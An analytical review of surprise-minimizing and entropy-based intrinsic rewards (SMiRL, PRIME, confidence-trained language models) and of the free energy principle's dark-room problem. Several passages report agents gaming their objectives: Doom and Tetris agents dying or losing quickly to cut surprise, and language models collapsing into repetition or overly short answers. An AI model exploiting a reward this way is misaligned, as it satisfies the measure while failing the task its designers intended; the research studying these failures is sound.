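The agents discussed so far all received a reward for their task and differed in how they weighed variation in that reward. An agent can also train without a task reward, learning only to make its observations predictable. This is enough to produce expert play in some video games, but in others the agent stands still or ends the game as quickly as it can.

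In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth, Geng and colleagues proposed "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", a method for training such agents. They started from the idea, taken partly from the free energy account of the brain, that living things survive by keeping their surroundings orderly. They wanted to know whether the same drive would produce useful behaviour in a machine.

### How the method works

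During each episode, such as a game of Tetris, the method records every state the agent visits and fits a probability distribution p to that record. When the agent acts and reaches a new state s, its reward is

r = log p(s)

which is the surprise of s with its sign reversed. The method then adds s to the record, refits p and repeats. Each new episode starts a new record.

In Tetris, the distribution records the share of the time so far that each cell of the board has been full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward, and finding it full contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30. If the cell has been full 90% of the time, the two values are swapped. So the reward depends on how closely the board matches its usual state, whether that is mostly empty or mostly full.

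The same board can therefore earn different rewards in different episodes. Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, so Berseth and colleagues give the policy two extra inputs, the parameters of p and the number of steps so far. The agent can then take into account how its actions will change p. In their example, a robot builds a shelter in changeable weather. Building is unfamiliar at first, but life indoors is much more predictable than life outside.

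The reward limits the entropy of the agent's states because it lowers their average surprise, which is a cross-entropy and so is never less than their entropy. The target distribution in this cross-entropy is the agent's own recent past, which contains no goal, unlike the fixed target distribution discussed earlier.

Strictly, the ceiling applies to entropy within an episode. Suppose an agent picks one of two rooms at random at the start of each episode and stays there. Its surprise soon falls almost to zero in every episode, but the entropy of its room choice across episodes is still 1 bit.

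### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

The Tetris board in the experiments was 4 cells wide and 10 high, and each piece covered three cells. Four pieces have exactly enough cells to fill three rows, so the stack stays level only if the agent clears three rows for every four pieces. If it clears none, it loses after at most 13 pieces. SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly and without losing, about as well as an agent trained directly on a penalty for losing. Two agents rewarded for novelty, ICM and RND, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse with training. These results are averages over six training runs.

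Berseth and colleagues also tested agents in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, in which enemies throw fireballs at the player. Over six runs of each scenario, SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents took more damage as training went on.

In a third group of tests, a simulated two-legged robot slid towards a cliff, stood on a treadmill moving backwards at 1 metre per second, or balanced on a pedestal while boxes hit it. Over twelve runs of each test, SMiRL reduced the share of episodes in which the robot fell. The novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because there are many ways to fall.

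Minimizing surprise did not always lead the agent to the most predictable place. In a haunted house, enemies chase the agent, and the only safe room lies beyond doors that move between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the robot's gait on the treadmill.

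Adding the surprise reward to an ordinary task reward sped up learning in Tetris, Doom and the robot walking task. The benefit was largest in the walking task and the harder Doom scenario. In those two, Berseth and colleagues averaged their results over twelve runs and also found fewer falls and deaths. This makes sense because a robot that rarely falls learns little from a penalty for falling, while the surprise reward gives it feedback at every step.

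Researchers can also give the agent a goal directly. When Berseth and colleagues started the Tetris record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. Starting the robot's record with eight recordings of walking helped it learn to walk even faster. In both cases, the researchers chose which states would be unsurprising, much as a designer chooses a target distribution.

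### Agents that learned to lose

The appendix to *SMiRL* describes what the agents did before the researchers adjusted the games. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible because each death returned them to a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents could keep entropy low by stacking every piece in the same tower and losing quickly. The researchers added "soft resets", so that a loss clears the board but the episode and its record continue.

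The Tetris reward gives agents another reason to lose. It is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so each step can only lower the total, and losing early avoids the later steps. With soft resets, the surprises continue after a loss, and the suddenly empty board is itself a surprise.

I count these adjustments as part of the goal. Any designer has to decide what happens after a game ends, and can reasonably choose a rule that makes losing unattractive. But someone who reads only that SMiRL plays Tetris without a task reward might miss how much that rule contributes. The robot results depend less on such choices. When Berseth and colleagues repeated them with fixed-length episodes that continued after a fall, the robot still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, though the treadmill proved difficult.

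### What makes an environment suitable

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that unexpected things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. They acknowledge that in static environments "SMiRL may trivially find low entropy policies". To measure instability, they compare the entropy of the states reached by a surprise minimizer, a novelty seeker (RND) and an agent acting at random. They subtract the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and add the differences. A negative total means that lowering entropy takes more skill than raising it.

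| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimizer minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| *Assault* (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *RiverRaid* (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The measure depends on how well training went. In *RiverRaid*, the surprise minimizer ended up with more entropy than the random agent, so it had failed to minimize surprise.

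A negative total also doesn't show that the resulting behaviour will be useful. In the town whose cleaning crew fails on one day in five, a department that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to send the crew produces 0.97 bits of entropy. A novelty seeker could raise this to 1 bit, and a surprise minimizer would lower it to zero by keeping the crew at home. These two changes add up to −0.94, so the town counts as unstable, even though its streets fill with garbage predictably when nobody acts. The measure compares agents with random action, not with inaction, so it can't distinguish disorder in the environment from disorder that the random agent creates.

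SMiRL does well in Tetris because pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, and the most stable board it can maintain is also one the designers want.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Most earlier work on learning without a task reward instead rewarded agents for surprise. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that this made agents explore efficiently in several difficult tasks where rewards were hard to find. An agent in a maze, for example, soon gets little reward from the rooms it can predict, so it moves on to others.

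The weakness of rewarding surprise is that learning removes only the surprise that comes from having a wrong model, and the entropy of the outcomes remains. Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 pictures at random each second. Every picture carries 10 bits of surprise, even for an agent that knows how the television works. A new room may also carry 10 bits at first, but almost none once the agent knows it. An agent rewarded for surprise will therefore end up in front of the television. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) calls this the noisy-TV problem and notes that it often persists despite attempts to fix it.

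A surprise minimizer has the opposite problem. It will happily leave the television, but it has no reason to explore a quiet maze. (The corresponding puzzle about animals is why they don't just stay in a dark room.)

### Switching between the two

Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between the two rewards. At the start of each episode, it decides whether to minimize or maximize surprise. At the end, it compares the entropy of the states it visited with that of a random agent, and gives the chosen direction a score of

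|H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

Over many episodes, the agent comes to favour the direction with the higher score, but still occasionally tries the other. The reasoning is that a random agent can't respond to what it observes, so a large difference from the random agent in either direction is a sign of control.

They tested it on a static maze with one goal and on a grid where butterflies fly about at random and disappear when the agent catches them. Each result is an average over five runs.

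| Environment | Surprise minimizer | Surprise maximizer | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stands still | Finds the goal | Maximizes surprise and finds the goal |
| Butterflies, 32 × 32 grid | Catches butterflies | Avoids them | Minimizes surprise and catches over half |
| Butterflies, 10 × 10 grid | Catches butterflies | Avoids them | Maximizes surprise and avoids them |
| Tetris | Survives | Not successful | Minimizes surprise and survives |

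Hugessen and colleagues conclude that the switching agent earns high task rewards in all of these environments, but the small butterfly grid is an exception. Even a random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so catching or avoiding them changes the entropy by about the same small amount. The switching agent learned to avoid them. On the large grid, it also avoided butterflies when the researchers packed the grid with them, but it caught almost all of them when there were very few.

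As intended, the score identified the direction in which the agent had more control. Whether that direction is also useful depends on the game. In a set of simplified Atari games, the agent did about as well on *Freeway* and *Breakout* as one trained on the task reward. But in *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, a skilled player and a random one produce similar entropy, so no reward based on entropy could distinguish them.

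### Paying only for surprise that learning can remove

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, published in July, replace the switch with a single reward. They call their method PRIME. In principle, it pays for information about how the environment works and charges for randomness that no amount of learning would remove:

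reward = information gain − λ × remaining randomness

With λ = 0.5, their setting, the television would score 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5 for an agent that already understands it. An unopened door scores 1 if, as far as the agent knows, it is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms. Once the agent has opened the door and learned where it leads, the door scores 0.

In practice, PRIME estimates information gain mainly by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each situation. Furutanpey and Dustdar had also planned to use disagreement among several learned value estimates, but this signal shrank to about one ten-millionth and contributed almost nothing.

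PRIME was tested on 10 × 10 versions of the butterfly grid and the maze, with the same settings and 15 runs for each. The maze figures give the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the runs.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between prediction models | 1.72 | 100% |
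| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL clearly collapsed in the maze, but the case for PRIME is weaker because RND, an older curiosity method, nearly matched it on butterflies and beat it in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that RND succeeds at both tasks and leave a direct comparison with the switching agent for later work.

PRIME also succeeds with butterflies partly because it counts the number still alive as part of the situation, so each catch makes every position on the grid new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar identify this as the main source of novelty in the task. If the counts had used only the agent's position, a catch would not have earned this novelty bonus. Berseth and colleagues similarly note that SMiRL's behaviour depends strongly on which observations the designer includes.

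By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen from 79% to 4%, and the other agents without a task reward declined too. The agent trained on the task reward kept reaching the exit every time in 14 of its 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar's theory predicts the decline, because once the agent knows the maze, it gets no reward for either walking to the exit or standing still. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a real task, which seems a better use for curiosity than relying on it for a lasting goal.

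### Language models trained on their own confidence

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to be more certain of their own answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for low average entropy in these distributions, without telling them whether their answers were right.

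SMiRL reduces the entropy of the states an agent encounters, which a Tetris agent can do only by changing the board. The entropy here is that of a language model's answers, which the model can reduce by changing what it writes while the problem stays the same. It can become certain of a wrong answer to 17 × 24, for example, but the product is still 408. Low answer entropy is useful only if the model's confident answers tend to be right.

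The choice of which entropy to measure also matters. A model that writes "0.5" half the time and "1/2" the other half is uncertain about its wording but not about its answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) therefore groups answers by meaning before calculating their entropy. A model that has just written out a mistaken calculation may also be very sure of the result. As *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the probability of a final answer then reflects its consistency with the preceding reasoning, rather than uncertainty about the answer itself.

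Accuracy often rose all the same. These are Prabhudesai and colleagues' results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | Harder competition problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 11.0% |
| Reward for correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| Reward for low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

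The middle row controls for formatting, because models often lose marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Formatting explains all of the gain on the easiest problems but less than a third of the gain on the hardest. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large improvements from training on a single unlabelled example, which suggests the method brings out abilities the model already has.

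### When confidence settles on the wrong answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits. They analyse a related reward, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also uses. The model solves a problem several times, and every solution that reaches the most common answer gets a reward. If that answer has probability p, a full update changes it to

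p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training lets the model move in one update. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, and w = 2. After one update, the wrong answer has a probability of 57% and the right one 25%. After three, they have 84% and 9%. If the right answer had started with the 40%, it would have been the one to reach 84%.

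He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, as long as that answer stays the most common and each update raises its probability. They extend the analysis to entropy rewards. When they used an entropy reward to train a small model separately on each of 25 problems, it became more certain of its original answer in 22 cases, whether that answer was right or wrong, and changed its answer in the other three.

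On a set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy first rose and then fell under every tested reward of this kind. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Models with an entropy reward ended up repeating themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models rewarded for the total probability of an answer wrote answers that were too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.

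*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found that rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only models with extra mathematical training. One model without that training improved for a while on science questions, then drifted towards giving a single output, which guarantees perfect agreement. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces a similar decline to a loop in which training on wrong majority answers makes the model produce more of them. Leaving the wrong answers out of training kept the model stable.

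Small training sets seem safer. He et al. saw no collapse over 600 steps when training on 128 problems or fewer, but training always collapsed with 512. The model's results on other tests improved even when it trained on just 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that last result by how training combines many problems into one update. The result looks paradoxical if one considers each problem separately, but at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong votes on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct votes push it in a shared direction. In their tests, reversing 30% of the correct labels at random left the average direction of training intact. Reversing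 about the same share according to answer length turned that direction by about 97 degrees, so training no longer moved the model in the right direction.

Rewards for confidence have a milder version of this fault because they favour the same kind of answer on every problem. Wilson and colleagues found that these rewards measurably skewed the direction of training. Rewards based on majority votes did not, but they still produced a weaker model than training on the true answers. After 20 training steps with majority votes, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2% of a set of competition problems, up from 74.7%. Training on the true answers raised that figure to 84.5%.

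A model can become overconfident without any reward for confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained a small model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Its accuracy on a separate test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy among the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a common sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. Sumit and colleagues corrected much of this overconfidence without using any correct answers. After each round, they rescaled the model's probabilities so that their average entropy returned to the level at which its confidence had originally matched its accuracy. This raises the entropy of an overconfident model, but it doesn't change which answer the model prefers.

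## Why does a surprise-minimizing creature not stay in a dark room?

SMiRL takes its aim from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that perception, learning and action all serve to keep an organism's surprise low. A surprise-minimizing agent in a quiet maze stands still, but animals eventually leave quiet places, and critics have long asked how the principle could explain that.

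The principle starts from the observation that an organism can survive in only a few states. A fish has to stay in water, and a human body has to stay near 37°C. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) argues that an organism keeps returning to a small number of states, so the distribution of its states has low entropy. To survive, it therefore has to avoid states that would be surprising for an organism of its kind.

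An organism can't easily calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider everything that might have caused what it senses. It can calculate an upper limit, the free energy:

free energy = surprise + divergence of the organism's belief from the correct belief

Suppose a deer thinks there is a 10% chance of a wolf nearby, and then hears a rustle. A wolf would make that sound with probability 0.8, and the wind alone with probability 0.2. The overall probability of a rustle is therefore 0.26, so its surprise is 1.94 bits. If the deer keeps its old belief, its free energy is 2.12 bits. If it raises the chance of a wolf to the correct 31%, its free energy falls to 1.94 bits. Perception can't lower free energy further, but action can change what the deer hears next.

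Predictive processing, a closely related family of theories, describes the brain as a hierarchy that predicts its input and works to reduce its prediction errors.

The objection is that a surprise-minimizing creature should go into a dark, silent room and stay, because it would find almost nothing there to mispredict. According to a passage quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, friends and colleagues invariably responded this way when they first heard the idea. Sims (2017) separates three complaints in *The Problems with Prediction*: the theory seems to recommend shutting out all stimulation, it seems unable to explain play and exploration, and attempts to repair it may leave it with no content.

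### Surprise relative to a model

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton begins with a dilemma for the theory that creatures minimize surprise. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, a creature's best plan is to block out sensation. If it depends on how the creature interprets the world, and any interpretation is allowed, the theory becomes true by definition.

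Friston accepts that surprise depends on the creature, and argues that this solves the problem. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, but the principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations under the creature's model m (strictly a cross-entropy). The model includes the creature's body, its inherited expectations and what it has learned. A creature that expects a rich, changing world finds a dark room very surprising and leaves, while cave animals expect darkness and stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) therefore calls the problem a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

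The distinction is sound, but it doesn't explain why a person gets out of bed. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 1/3 to being asleep in a dark bedroom, 1/4 to being at work, 1/4 to being awake at home and 1/6 to being elsewhere. Dividing their time in these proportions gives an average surprise of 1.96 bits. Staying asleep in the bedroom forever gives only 1.58 bits, because that is the most likely state under the model. As with the thermostats, always choosing the most likely outcome under the target distribution minimizes cross-entropy.

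Friston would answer that the model has to predict sequences. He writes that it must embody "itinerant wandering through sensory states", and a creature whose model expects eight hours of sleep would find a twentieth hour in bed very surprising. This answer works, but now the expected daily routine explains the behaviour, and minimizing surprise just means following that routine.

Thornton illustrates this point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All of them minimize surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. A third expects texture and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

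Friston replies that only one robot will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select that one. But the robot that expects blobs seems a strong candidate, since it is hardly ever surprised, and it would be useless for filming football. Clark objects that comparing the robots requires specifying their job and the period over which to average. Friston answers that the job is to minimize free energy over time, and that whatever keeps it low for longer exists for longer. Persistence is then the criterion for selection, and animals with different amounts of sensory variety can meet it. A mole probably has a less varied sensory life than a fox, yet the same woodland can support both.

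Friston acknowledges the circularity, saying that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist" and comparing this to the tautology in natural selection. He adds that the principle still has content, because the free energy bound explains why creatures need perception. That may be so, but it doesn't let us predict which creatures will leave the room.

### Can the reply explain anything?

Sun and Firestone argue in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger doesn't explain why the creature would leave, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of hunger need not give the creature a reason to eat. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

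Sun and Firestone agree that Friston's reply lets the theory explain why a creature would leave the room, but they worry that it could explain any behaviour the same way. On this account, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. They compare this to a dispute over behaviourism, which tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without reward, such as talking to themselves, B.F. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky thought this answer was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing, and Sun and Firestone think the same of Friston's reply.

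They also ask why a thirsty person should drink. If the person predicts "I am drinking" but isn't, drinking removes the mismatch, but so does dropping the prediction, which takes less effort. Treating the prediction as impossible to revise doesn't fit the behavior of people on hunger strike, who revise a similar prediction about eating.

In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer both points with optimistic predictions. A famished body goes on expecting adequate glucose with high precision, meaning that it gives this expectation a lot of weight against contrary evidence. Suppose that, on a thirst scale from 0 to 10, the body expects 0 with a weight of 9 and the senses signal 10 with a weight of 1. The weighted average is 1, so the belief hardly moves, and most of the mismatch remains until the person drinks. With the weights swapped, the belief moves to 9, leaving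 little mismatch for drinking to correct. In a hunger striker, a social or political expectation temporarily has more weight than the body's.

This is a real mechanism, and it answers the question about drinking. But the relative weight plays the same role as the strength of a desire in ordinary psychology. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept this, since they see no essential difference between desires and predictions. They say the theory is testable because all of an organism's behaviour must follow once someone specifies the organism, its niche and its initial expectations.

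Sun and Firestone responded in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by describing a room that meets every bodily expectation, with a thermostat and a drip that supplies the right balance of nutrients. Most people would still want to leave. One could explain this by adding optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but these are optimistic only because the person wants friends and hikes, and someone who prefers solitude would need different ones.

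Their other example is harder to answer. Suppose someone expects to drink too much at a party and therefore brings less cash. If predictions fulfil themselves, this person's prediction should lead to more drinking, and friends who hear of it should help it come true. But people often act to prevent what they predict. A defender of the theory could reply that the person also predicts staying sober and gives that prediction more weight. One prediction would then function as a belief and the other as a desire, which the theory was meant to merge.

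Klein, commenting on the exchange, adds that a theory can fit all behaviour without describing how the brain produces it. Brains have tight limits on space, speed and energy, and he thinks considering those limits would help more than showing that the theory can fit another case.

### Curiosity and accurate models

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that a creature that wants to avoid surprise over a long future has to learn about the world now, so it will leave the room even if that means more prediction error at first. After the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the dark-room objection in a recent book, Lundh (2026) presented the same reasoning in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name. Lundh quotes Friston and co-authors, who say that we would first turn on the lights when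 entering a dark room, because that resolves uncertainty.

Sun and Firestone ask how long this future is, since Seth and colleagues don't say. They also point to people who replay a favourite song even though they learn little from it, and to a dying patient who takes a long-postponed trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than a hypothesis itself. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it means only a particular model within the framework can explain why an animal leaves a room.

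*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) argues, using a simulated agent, that the puzzle arises mainly from an assumption inherited from traditional cognitive science, that agents should have accurate models of the world. If a model only has to be accurate, a creature in the dark can learn to expect darkness. The textbook that Lundh reviews similarly argues that a model that only copied the outside world would lead an organism to decay along with its surroundings, so the model must also specify the conditions the organism needs.

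Baltieri and Buckley's diagnosis seems right, and it explains why the two sides misunderstand each other. To get a creature out of the room, its model has to be wrong about the room in a specific way that benefits the creature. Lundh is sympathetic to the theory but doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about which states are likely, and warns against reducing values to beliefs.

### Expected free energy in two rooms

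Active inference, the theory of action that goes with the free energy principle, scores plans by their expected free energy. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives a common form for one future step:

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(o|s)]

Here Q(o) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o) is its preference distribution, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. The first term, the risk, is the divergence between the two. The second term, the ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe even if it knows the hidden state s. The agent favours plans with a low total.

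Adding and subtracting the entropy of the predicted observations turns this into

G = average surprise under the preferences − information gain

where information gain is the number of bits the observation is expected to reveal about the hidden state.

Suppose an agent can stay in a dark room or go to a lit room with a table that has food on it half the time. The light is poor, so the agent mistakes food for a bare table, or the reverse, one time in ten. The dark room has no ambiguity because the agent always observes darkness there, whatever the room contains. All scores are in bits.

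| Preferences (dark, food, bare table) | Dark room, risk | Lit room, risk | Lit room, ambiguity | Lit room, total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.47 | 2.79 | Stay |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.05 | Leave |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 1.29 | Leave |

All three rows describe the same rooms with different preferences. If the agent divides its remaining preference evenly between food and a bare table, it stays in the dark room whenever its preference for darkness exceeds 0.42. With perfect light the threshold rises to 0.5, and with light too poor to reveal anything it falls to 1/3. Curiosity can therefore make the agent leave when its preference for darkness is between 1/3 and 0.5, but not when it is stronger.

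The second row supports Seth and colleagues, since this agent has no preference between the three observations and leaves to find out what is on the table. But the effect may not last. If the contents of the table never change and the agent already knows them, the information gain is zero and both rooms score 1.58. PRIME's success in its maze faded for the same reason. An agent with flat preferences is also drawn to a noisy television. If it regards 1,024 pictures as equally desirable, a random sequence of them has a risk of zero, while a still picture has a risk of 10 bits.

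### A goal under another name

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem because a human doesn't expect to be in a dark room for long. It also explains that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. Without them, the minimum is just a good fit between the model and the world. The solution therefore depends mostly on the agent's preferences.

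*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) states that specifying the preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. It cites a proof that, with a suitable planning method and a finite number of steps, minimizing expected free energy also maximizes reward. Rewards are converted into preferences in the same way that utilities were converted into a target distribution for the thermostats.

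Kiefer notes that an agent does not need a separate preference distribution, since it can use one model both to predict what will happen and to define what ought to happen. Its preferences then depend heavily on its history. An agent that learned this model in a dark room would prefer the dark, much as SMiRL's agents come to favour whatever kind of board they have been maintaining.

Defenders of active inference can fairly reply that every theory of action has to get its goals from somewhere, and that evolution is a good source. Active inference also measures curiosity and preference in the same units, so a designer needn't choose a separate bonus for exploring. But Feldbaum's dual controller also derives exploration from a single objective, and it ignores information that won't reduce later losses.

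### When ignorance looks like success

The preference distribution can mislead an agent even when the goal is sensible. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right. The agents had to learn what each move does.

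The preferences varied in two ways. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while soft ones spread it according to distance from the goal. Shaped preferences specified a different target square for each step, while unshaped ones specified only the final goal. Ten agents of each kind had 200 attempts each.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | Every agent succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards |
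| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures later |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% succeeding |
| Hard, unshaped | A smaller drop, but slightly fewer successes overall |

The agents with unshaped preferences came to rank some failing plans above successful ones because they had rarely tried the failing plans and didn't know where they led. When a preference is sharply peaked, a vague prediction diverges less from it than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

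A simplified calculation shows how this can rank failure above success. Suppose that at every step the goal square has a preference of 0.92 and the other eight squares have 0.01 each. If the agent follows a plan it knows will succeed, it is still certain to be on the wrong square for the first three steps. Suppose the agent also has an unfamiliar plan, and thinks that under it all nine squares are equally likely at each step.

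| Plan | Total risk over four steps | Total risk plus entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Unfamiliar | 11.0 | 23.7 |
| Known never to reach the goal | 26.6 | 26.6 |

The unfamiliar plan ranks first of the three on risk alone. The agent always sees which square of this grid it is on, so there is no ambiguity, and its preferences affect the score only through a divergence. Expected utility depends on both this divergence and entropy. When entropy is added back, as in the last column, the successful plan ranks first.

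Torresan and colleagues suggest that softer preferences limit the problem, but their evidence is thin. Without shaping, agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time at the goal and agents with hard preferences spent 14.2%, out of a possible 20%. Shaping with hard preferences clearly worked, since it gave one successful route a low risk at every step. But the designer must already know a route, and agents with these shaped preferences learned less about the rest of the grid.

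The agents without shaping still succeeded fairly often because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each move and chose the move with the highest total, instead of following the top-ranked plan. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the mistake, since trying an unfamiliar plan shows the agent where it leads.

### Keeping options open

The maximum occupancy principle tries to do without preferences. It proposes that agents act so as to produce the greatest variety of future actions and states. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested, only variety in actions counted, and the value of a plan was

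V = E[Σ γᵗ H(a|state at time t)]

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action and γ, the discount factor, was 0.99. An agent that could choose freely among five actions forever would have a value of about 161 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A dead agent has only one "action" left, staying put, so death has a value of zero. The agent looks for food because eating lets it go on choosing.

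Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this agent with an active inference agent on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy and a meal restored 15, up to a maximum of 30. A source might be empty, and the agent could find out only by going there. The active inference agent strongly disfavoured running out of energy but had no other preference between locations or energy levels.

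They then varied how strictly the active inference agent followed its scores, without changing its preferences. It chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−dG), so its choices were fairly random at low d and almost always the best-scoring ones at high d. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased its average survival from 539 steps to 4,883 and reduced the entropy of its location from 2.7 nats to 0.7.

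An entropy of 2.7 nats corresponds to spending equal time on about 15 squares, and 0.7 nats to splitting the time equally between two. At the highest setting, agents spent 99.8% of their time at a single food source, so the remaining entropy may mostly reflect which corner each agent chose. Staying by the food is very close to Sun and Firestone's comfortable room. Since the agents' preferences included little beyond staying alive, settling there succeeded by their own standard, and low entropy helped them survive.

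The maximum occupancy agent lived about as long as the active inference agent with d = 0.8, but it travelled between the food sources more often (13.3 times per thousand steps, against 3.8) and spent less of its time on food (26%, against 41%). Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that their agent both explores and survives, while active inference trades one for the other. Their conclusion holds when lifespans are similar, but the active inference agents that stayed in one place lived far longer.

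The result also depends on how large a penalty the designers set for death. They have to set one because, in active inference, each further step of life adds to the expected free energy that the agent minimizes. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the penalty to zero, agents with d up to about 2.5 ranked being nearly dead above being well fed, and were in effect "rewarded for starving". The preference assigned to zero energy, one in a million, implies a penalty of 1,382, but with that value the agents lived long and did little. The main experiments used 100, which kept the agents alive and active.

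Maximum occupancy also depends on how death is modelled. Kiefer objects that a dead body gains entropy as it decays. Its boundary with its surroundings breaks down and its matter spreads towards equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, so an agent that really maximized entropy should find death attractive. The simulated agents avoid death only because the programmers represent it as a state in which nothing further happens.

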